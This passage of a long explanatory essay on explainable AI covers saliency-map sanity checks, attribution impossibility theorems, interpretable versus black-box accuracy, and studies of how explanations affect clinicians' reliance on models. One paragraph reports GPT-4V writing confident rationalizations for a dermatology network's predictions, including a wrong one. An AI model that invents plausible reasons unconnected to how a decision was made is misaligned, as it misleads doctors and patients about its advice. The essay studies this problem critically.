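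The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of 99. For a particular set, the true figure will be within about three percentage points of 90% roughly two times in three. More importantly, the average can hide poor results for one group, just as a trial result can. If a hospital has 900 adults and 100 children, the lists might be right for 855 adults (95%) and only 45 children (45%), which is still 900 out of 1,000. The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for children, but only if it suspects the problem and has enough children with known diagnoses. With fewer than nine such children, the method can guarantee 90% only by listing every diagnosis.

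The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift because the new patient doesn't come from the same population. Suppose the mole photographed beside a ruler really is a melanoma, and the patient goes to a clinic where nobody uses rulers. Without the ruler, the model gives melanoma a score of only 0.15, which is below the cut-off of 0.30. The list then contains only "benign", which is wrong, even though such a short list suggests little uncertainty.

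Such lists could also suit driving. If Uber's software in Tempe had kept "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" on a list instead of switching between labels, it could have planned for the most dangerous of them. The calibration cases would have to come from many separate drives, though, because successive camera images from one drive are nearly identical.

### Acting on a score in practice

MASAI was partly a test of acting on a model's score, because the score decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows how much such a rule depends on the software. Version 1.7 of Transpara, the program MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so under MASAI's rule only one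 radiologist would have read the mammogram in more than half of those cases. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the program, since ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used an AI risk score to decide which women with clear mammograms needed another examination. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women the AI system rated as high-risk, those who had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. Acting on a score that came without reasons therefore brought a large benefit. But all the women in this comparison had high scores, so it shows that the scan helped them, not that the AI system chose better than a simpler rule, such as scanning women with dense breasts.

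## Whether explanations match what the network computed

A dermatologist would have accepted the caption "irregular border, uneven colour" as the reason for the mole's high score, but the network had responded to the ruler. Post-hoc methods ought to be more accurate than that caption because most of them compute their scores from the network itself. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether those scores depend on what the network learned and whether they predict how its output changes when the input changes.

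### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real link between image and label for a heatmap to show. Those networks memorized more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones.

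Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed a lot when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through the layers, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the plus and minus signs no longer matched the original ones.

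A radiologist who sees a crisp outline of the lungs therefore can't tell by eye whether the network learned anything about lungs. This warning has held up, but the test turned out to be a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on it. One common measure of how similar two heatmaps A and B are includes the factor

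(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two identical maps get 1. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero and get almost 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would beat nearly every real method.

The scrambling test also leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant however the layers above are scrambled, and a faithful heatmap should keep showing that. Guided backpropagation had failed the scrambling test, but when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred copies and observed the output, it identified the important regions better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

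Other corrections support the same conclusion. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights.

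LIME and a sampling version of SHAP have a separate problem because they score patches that a program cuts out of the image beforehand. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the shapes in their heatmaps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals after full randomization, although the pixel ranking had changed a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the scrambling checks necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' results, whether the checks are even necessary depends on how researchers measure the change.

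### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on one output, hoping they will agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. One gave the example of a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against.

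The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One network predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven facts about a defendant. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two rankings of the facts were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement on the top five facts was higher, but any two lists of five drawn from seven facts must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

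Disagreement doesn't prove any of the methods wrong, because they may be measuring different things, as they were for the patient with both findings. The COMPAS results are consistent with this. The gradient agreed with its smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures the slope near the case, and the second is closer to a comparison with a baseline.

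People choose between conflicting explanations without knowing which question they need answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners such explanations, 86% of the responses indicated either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree more. That would spare engineers the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading about the question the engineers need answered.

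### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient's risk would fall if a blood measurement, now 10, came down a little. Three networks give these risks, and the baseline for the explanation is a measurement of 0:

| Network | Risk at 0 | Risk at 9 | Risk at 10 | Risk at 11 | Score for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | +30 points |
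| B | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | +30 points |
| C | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | +30 points |

With a single input, any method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline must give that input +30 points in all three cases. But lowering the measurement helps the patient under network A, harms them under B and does nothing under C.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this happens with many inputs too. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property in this example. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of a separate function of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

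The theorem also makes two assumptions. The input has to be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline has to include values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models has to be rich enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

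specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's guaranteed rates of correct answers for each of the two kinds. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee better.

This means that the scores can't, in general, be read as predictions. An input with a score of zero may still affect the output, and raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output. People do read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

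The theorem concerns a rich family of networks as a whole, but the one a hospital has trained might behave much more simply. The usual methods give the right answer for a linear model, as does the plain gradient for very small changes to the input. The proof also doesn't cover yes/no inputs such as asthma.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on real networks, ten trained on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all, then checked the predictions by running altered copies of the data through the networks. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, whereas an engineer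 would ask about a whole object, such as a ruler, that covers thousands of them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and suggests scoring groups of inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to change the input and run the network again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to detect a 1% change in output when inputs move by up to 5%. For one input, five random trials would find such an effect over 90% of the time, but ten inputs changed together require about 20,000 trials, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is still practical for testing whether a network relies on a ruler or watermark, but not for testing every pixel in an X-ray.

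### Agreement with experts and change under intervention

Medical studies often judge a heatmap by whether it covers the area an expert marked, which measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to change the highlighted area and see whether the output changes. If a model relied on the ruler beside a mole, a heatmap highlighting the mole's border would match the expert's marking better than one highlighting the ruler, even though changing the ruler would alter the output and changing the border would not.

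In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps of chest X-rays with radiologists' markings and found that the heatmaps located disease less well than radiologists did. This is a good reason not to use the heatmaps to locate disease. They may have misrepresented what the networks used, or the networks may have used something other than the disease, as the COVID-19 classifiers did.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, ran both tests on networks that look for breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Agreement is the area that the heatmap and the pathologists' marking share, divided by the area that either covers. Faithfulness is the average drop in the network's probability as a program replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average value.

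| Method | Agreement with pathologists (best network) | Drop in probability (average of three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three ways of cutting up the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, ranked first on agreement and a close second to SHAP on faithfulness, while plain Grad-CAM ranked last on both. A hospital therefore does not necessarily have to choose between agreement and faithfulness. da Silva reports that the gap in agreement between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the study's own confidence intervals are far apart, so the significance of this gap is unclear.

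da Silva also found that more accurate networks had heatmaps closer to the pathologists' markings, and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. With only three networks, the evidence is thin. The agreement scores also cover only tumours that the network correctly detected, whereas a pathologist most needs to know why it went wrong.

Intervention can mislead, because an altered image can change a network's output merely by being strange. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order each method ranked them and averaged the network's confidence along the way, so a lower average means a more faithful ranking. They either painted the patches black or blocked them inside the network, which then computed as if they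 weren't there.

| Order of removal | Painted black | Blocked inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black paint, the methods seemed no better than chance, probably because a scan with black squares looks like nothing in the training data. With blocking, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance. A hospital could therefore approve or reject the same heatmap depending on whether its test used black paint or blocking. The network got only 57% of the scans right, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network, but the problem with black paint is probably more general. Replacing pixels with an average value, as da Silva did, could cause a milder form of the same problem.

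Attributions for the internal features of language models show a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 such features with the effect of changing each feature. The size of the score correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28), but its sign was almost no help in predicting the effect's direction. Direction matters to a doctor who wants to know whether a finding raised or lowered a risk.

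Hospitals have little of this evidence for the tools they might use. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the validity of heatmaps for whole tissue slides "has barely been investigated", although researchers use them widely to check models.

### Are these explanations rationalizations?

Critics object that post-hoc explanations are rationalizations. An explanation can come after the fact without being a rationalization, as the NTSB's explanation of the Tempe crash did. A better test is whether the same reason would have been given if something else had produced the decision. The *Frogger* sentences clearly fail this test because they had no connection to how the agent chose its moves.

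Integrated gradients and SHAP are harder to dismiss because their scores come from the network's behaviour. But a doctor who misreads a score as a prediction of what would happen if the measurement fell can harm a patient as much as one who relies on a made-up reason.

In *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher replied to the objection that such explanations are idealized models. Physicists can predict the pressure in a tyre accurately by treating gas molecules as points that don't attract each other, even though this is false. The reply works in a hospital only if the explanation leaves out nothing that affects the answer to the doctor's question, and somebody knows when the explanation stops working. Engineers know that the simple gas law fails when a gas is close to turning liquid. A score of +30 points doesn't show when the explanation fails,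 because networks A, B and C all produce that score. LIME's measure of fit partly helps, but it describes the average error over altered copies, and the doctor cares about one particular change.

John Zerilli, another philosopher, defends explanations that are incomplete but that people can read. This seems right, but in a safety-critical setting an explanation must not omit anything that would change what the doctor does. "Irregular border" might be a true part of the reason for a melanoma score, but the explanation would still be dangerous if most of the score came from the ruler in the photo. Zerilli's position would be strongest for incomplete reasons that guarantee the output, such as sufficient reasons, though these can be intractable to compute for a network.

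In 2023 Lee argued that people rationalize too, and that demanding reasons from networks will produce more rationalizations. This defends post-hoc explanations only if hospitals can safely rely on people's stated reasons. Hospitals mostly don't rely on those reasons alone. They also rely on a surgeon's training, record and colleagues, so the comparison supports testing a network at least as much as it supports accepting its explanations. The comparison also overlooks that engineers can rerun a network on the same case with one fact changed, as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a surgeon, so it seems reasonable to hold the network to a stricter standard.

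Lee's prediction is more convincing than the defence. If buyers reward explanations for sounding sensible, suppliers will produce ones that do, and a language model that imitates human reasons is well suited to this. The prediction would fail if buyers instead paid for explanations that correctly predict how changing the input affects the output.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring suppliers to state what a reader may conclude from an explanation. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years.

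Her plan relies on assumptions the bank never confirmed. She assumes that saving more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. The explanation is correct for one exact set of numbers, and with a complicated model all these assumptions could be false.

A card adds the missing conditions. Günther and colleagues made one for a model trained on old German credit data, which advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount, and housing and other loans don't matter. But it holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The checking account condition is odd, and an applicant or regulator who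 read it could ask the bank to explain it.

The proposal answers Fleisher's critics by showing people where the idealization stops working. It also gives the work to the supplier, who can run the model, rather than the applicant, who can't. Günther and colleagues describe a second card, for SHAP scores in medical diagnosis, which shows how stable the scores are and gives some information on whether they relate to the prediction.

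The loan model is a decision tree, so anyone can read the card's conditions off its branches. Verifying such conditions is harder for a neural network, because the supplier would have to show that no combination of values within the stated limits changes the answer. This is computationally intractable in the worst case. The supplier could instead test a large sample of combinations and state the result as a probability, but the card would then offer a weaker guarantee in the cases where people need it most. A card about age and income also can't include a ruler that nobody thought to make an input.

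### What result would settle the question

The theorem shows that explanations from SHAP and integrated gradients are not always faithful, so no result could establish that every post-hoc explanation is faithful. A useful experiment would test one method on one kind of network, for one question that doctors ask.

Researchers could train some melanoma networks on photographs with a planted shortcut, such as a ruler or a coloured patch, and others on photographs without one. One group of dermatologists would get a network's output and its explanation, then write down how they expect the score to change if the ruler were cropped out, the colour evened out or the border smoothed. A second group would make the same predictions from the photograph and the output, without the explanation. The researchers would then make each change in several ways, because an editing method such as black paint could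 itself affect the score, and count the correct predictions. The test photographs would have to come from a hospital not used in training and include cases the network got wrong.

The second group is needed because a good dermatologist can often guess what a sensible network would do. If the explanations helped only when the network's reasons were medically sensible, they would add nothing to that guess, and the criticism that they are rationalizations would still apply. If they also let dermatologists predict the effect of cropping out a ruler, even in photographs where the lesion's border looked suspicious too, that criticism would be wrong for that method and that use. The rate of wrong predictions would then show whether the method was safe enough for a clinic.

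## Whether an understandable model costs accuracy

A readable model would be a poor choice for a hospital if it missed many more cancers than an ordinary neural network. Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Ong and Gupta seem to make a similar assumption when they call neural networks the most accurate models. Cynthia Rudin thinks the conflict doesn't exist for most tabular data.

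### The Rashomon argument

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, turns one of Breiman's own observations against him. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in some class that comes within a small tolerance θ of the best one:

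error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

If the best model is wrong about 20% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes a simple model. Suppose the most accurate curve for risk by age has many small bumps, but any curve within two percentage points of it does about as well. A smooth curve will probably fit within that band.

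The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose that without chance, model A would be wrong about 10% of patients and model B about 15%. If chance then reverses the outcome for a random 20% of patients, an error rate e becomes

0.2 + 0.6e

The two error rates are now 26% and 29%, so the gap has shrunk from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, this brings B into the set.

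Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases than on their training data, which encourages careful developers to choose simpler ones. When they added noise to four real datasets, the usual validation procedure led to shallower decision trees.

Rudin also gives practical examples. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception. Similarly, no complex method beat logistic regression when Rudin predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York. The power company's engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data. An understandable model that starts out as accurate as a black box could therefore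 end up more accurate.

By this argument, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed, and a mathematically simple model may still be hard for a doctor to read. As an easy check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods first. If the methods all perform about equally well, searching for a readable model is probably worth the effort.

### When restricting the choice costs accuracy

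Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction on which models developers may choose. The best model in a restricted group can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But developers have limited data and rarely find the best model, so the error has two parts:

error = error of the best model in the group + shortfall from limited data

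A restriction can increase the first part and reduce the second. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | Any model | Readable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model | 10% | 13% |
| Total error after training on 500 patients | 18% | 16% |
| Total error after training on 500,000 patients | 10.5% | 13.2% |

In this example the restriction helps the hospital with few patients and harms the one with many.

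Readable models can also take more computing to find. One example is a rule of the form "yes if A, B or C", where each letter stands for a list of findings that must each be present or absent as specified. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that finding such a rule is intractable in the worst case, even when one exists that fits the data perfectly. A program can quickly find an equivalent rule in a longer form, but with 46 yes/no findings it has to consider 778,688 possible clauses, and the result may be unreadable. Rudin replies that current programs find accurate, small decision trees within seconds or minutes even for large datasets, so the worst case may be uncommon.

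The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and Rudin agrees that this can happen. Her argument applies only when there is enough noise and simple models can closely imitate the complex ones. She says that complex networks dominate image recognition and language because those problems aren't noisy; a photograph of a chair, for instance, always contains a chair.

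That seems right for chairs but doubtful for language, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. Complex networks still do better on language, so noise alone can't be enough for a simple model to match them. The same problem arises with medical images. Whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next two years is partly a matter of chance, but nobody has a short formula over pixel values that predicts it nearly as well as a network does. Babic and colleagues suggest looking for a way to summarize the data in far fewer numbers. If one exists, a simple model may be able to work from the summary.

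### Tables of patient data

Additive models do well on tabular data, where their strongest competitor is usually boosted trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data, and that additive models remain competitive with deep networks, particularly on small datasets. A boosted-tree model adds up hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, so a person can read a single tree but not the whole model.

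Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, compared all three on two medical tasks. One was a prediction about hospital patients in critical care, and the other was predicting depression from blood measurements. Half of the patients in each test were positive cases, so guessing would give 50%. These are some of the accuracies, by number of training patients:

| Model | Critical care, 100 | Critical care, 1,000 | Critical care, 3,000 | Depression, 1,000 | Depression, 3,000 |
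|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model (explainable boosting machine) | 74.1% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 68.5% | 76.2% | 74.9% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| Plain neural network | 67.3% | 75.7% | 72.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Transformer for tables | 71.2% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Rule list (CORELS) | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
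| Rules written by a language model | 70.0% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The additive model beat the plain network in every column. It was also ahead of the boosted trees with 100 training patients, about level with them at 1,000 and behind at 3,000, as Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis would lead us to expect. Each test had 1,000 patients, so differences of about a point could easily be chance. LightGBM's 2.9-point lead on depression is harder to dismiss as chance, and its sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) was also 2.9 points higher.

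The readable models in the table also differ a lot in accuracy. Xu and colleagues developed the last method, in which a language model writes and revises explicit rules. They describe its performance as comparable to that of the best methods, but its accuracy in these columns was three to nine points below the additive model's. It did better with only ten training patients, probably because the language model contributed medical knowledge that so few cases couldn't supply.

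Other evidence is mixed. For the pneumonia project, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, though the gap was much smaller on the project's larger dataset. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, where the best black box beat the main readable model by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this gap modest, but a hospital might consider it important. On tabular data, a good additive model often loses no measurable accuracy and sometimes loses two or three points, mostly when there is plenty of data.

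### Medical images

Images are harder because a person or a model first has to turn the pixels into meaningful features. Ji and colleagues point out that decision trees work well on features defined in advance but can't be trained together with a network that learns its own features. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks avoid this problem by keeping a deep network as the first step, so the accuracy comparison is between a partly readable network and an ordinary one.

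Barnett and colleagues reported that their prototype network for breast X-rays classified the edges of masses no less accurately than an ordinary network trained on the same data. But they had only 78 test images. If a network gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a loss that would matter in a clinic.

Koh and colleagues compared concept bottlenecks with ordinary networks on two tasks. On knee X-rays, the bottlenecks were at least as accurate. On photographs of birds, the ordinary network named the wrong species about 18% of the time, a bottleneck with both steps trained together about 20%, and bottlenecks with separately trained steps about 24%. Training the steps together makes it easier for concept scores to carry hidden information. The bird results therefore suggest that a more trustworthy explanation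 can mean a greater loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on tumours.

Testing on images from the same source as the training data can also exaggerate the accuracy lost by using an understandable model. If an ordinary network is two points more accurate because it recognizes rulers beside moles, those two points have no value to a hospital. Only a test on images from a hospital that didn't supply training data would show this.

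### Language models

The main drawbacks of understandable language models are that they need more computing and are less capable. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each node had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and people could often follow them connection by connection.

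Gao and colleagues estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of similar capability. Making the weights sparser made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, fewer than AlexNet had in 2012, so a hospital can't yet get a competitive medical assistant this way.

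*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the Rashomon effect to argue for restricting training to models that people can interpret. If many different networks predict text equally well, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the one that training happened to produce, and another training run could produce a network that works quite differently inside. This is a good reason to choose an interpretable model among equally capable ones, but it doesn't show that any interpretable model is as capable as a hospital needs.

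### Driving

The best-known results in driving don't fairly compare understandable models with opaque ones. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues won a planning competition held in simulation with software built largely from simple rules, beating planners that had learned from data. But the competition gave every planner the positions of surrounding road users, so it didn't test recognizing them in camera images, where deep networks are hardest to replace. Nvidia found that Alpamayo-R1 planned better when it also produced written reasons, but this only compares two versions of the same network.

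Neither result shows whether software with separate steps for labelling, prediction and braking, like Uber's in Tempe, is safer or less safe than a single network trained on the same drives. The Rashomon effect may well apply to driving software too. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studies sets of models that interpret street scenes about equally well but can have different explanations. However, cars using models with the same average accuracy may still differ in how well they brake for a pedestrian.

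### What two points are worth

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. An ordinary network with a sensitivity of 90% misses 6 cancers, and a readable one with a sensitivity of 88% misses 7.2, or about one more. A two-point drop in specificity would give about 199 more of the 9,940 healthy women a false alarm.

To make up for the missed cancer, the readable reasoning would have to help radiologists catch about one in six of the cancers the model misses, beyond those they would catch with the ordinary network. The radiologists would also have to avoid overruling the model when it was right.

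The readable model could also pay for itself by preventing a hidden fault. Suppose a shortcut would lower the ordinary network's sensitivity at some hospitals from 90% to 70%, which means 12 more missed cancers per 10,000 women. If p is the share of hospitals where reading the model would prevent such a fault, the gain matches the loss when

12p = 1.2

so p would have to be at least 10%. Only faults that ordinary testing would miss should count, which includes the asthma pattern but not the failures of the COVID-19 networks. Nobody knows how common such faults are, so this calculation can't tell a hospital which model to buy. It does suggest that a two-point loss could be worth accepting for a model with many undiscovered faults, and that a ten-point loss almost never would be.

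### A comparison that would settle the matter

For medical images, researchers could give two teams the same training images, computing budget and time. One team would build the best ordinary network it could and look for faults with any post-hoc tools. The other would build a prototype or concept model and correct any faults it found by reading the model. An independent group would then test both models at hospitals that neither team had seen, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. The time for corrections matters because Rudin's best argument is that people can improve a model they understand.

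If the two models disagreed about 10% of cancers, the test would need about 2,000 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in sensitivity. At 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that means records from about 330,000 women, which the archives of several national screening programmes could supply. If the readable model came within a point of the ordinary one, the assumed trade-off would be wrong for that task. If it fell five points behind even after the corrections, Rudin's stricter policy, which would ban black boxes where an equally accurate readable model exists, wouldn't apply to that task.

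For driving, the two teams would train on the same recorded drives. One would build a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking, and the other a system with separate steps whose labels and predictions people can read. Both systems would then face the same emergencies, including people crossing away from crosswalks, in a simulator that reacts to what the car does. Crashes are too rare for a short road test to show which of two good systems is safer, so the simulation would have to come first, and engineers would have to check it against real near-misses. The main measure would be how often each car hits someone. If the readable system hit people no more often than the single network, developers would have little reason to give up the kind of record that explained the Tempe crash.

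## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A faithful explanation of an accurate model doesn't help a patient if it doesn't change the doctor's decision. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to separate the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. A helpful explanation makes people follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

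Average accuracy can't show this by itself. Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases, and adding an explanation raises people's accuracy by G points when the model is right and lowers it by L points when it is wrong. The overall change is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

Suppose people gain 5 points when they follow the model and it is right, and lose 10 when they follow it and it is wrong. Each time they follow it, they gain 3.5 points on average if the model is right 90% of the time, but lose 1 point on average if it is right 60% of the time. In both cases, the explanation makes them more likely to follow the model.

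### Explanations that make people more obedient

Something close to this happened when Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from benign moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a neural network, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Everyone saw the network's prediction and its confidence. Some people, chosen at random, saw nothing else. Others also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The help changed their accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

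| Shown with the prediction | All photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation came with a larger gain than the bare prediction when the network was right and a larger loss when it was wrong. The loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in all four rows, so the explanations hardly helped people tell good advice from bad. The written explanation had the best average because the network was right 83% of the time. Anyone who had copied the network would have scored 83%, while people who used its help averaged 76%. If people reacted the same way to a worse network, the written explanation would beat the bare prediction only if the network was right in more than about 58% of cases.

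The four groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. But the extra harm from the written explanation when the network was wrong was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035).

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, produced these written explanations after being given the network's predictions, so they were rationalizations, much like the *Frogger* sentences. When the network mistook an unusual benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A system that produces reasons for whatever prediction it receives is unlikely to reveal that the prediction is wrong.

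### A heatmap that shows the fault

A heatmap computed from the network itself could give such a warning. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested this with deliberately biased models in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to diagnose the cause of patients' respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see predictions with heatmaps and the other 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician saw nine cases. Six of these included AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

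Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The models changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

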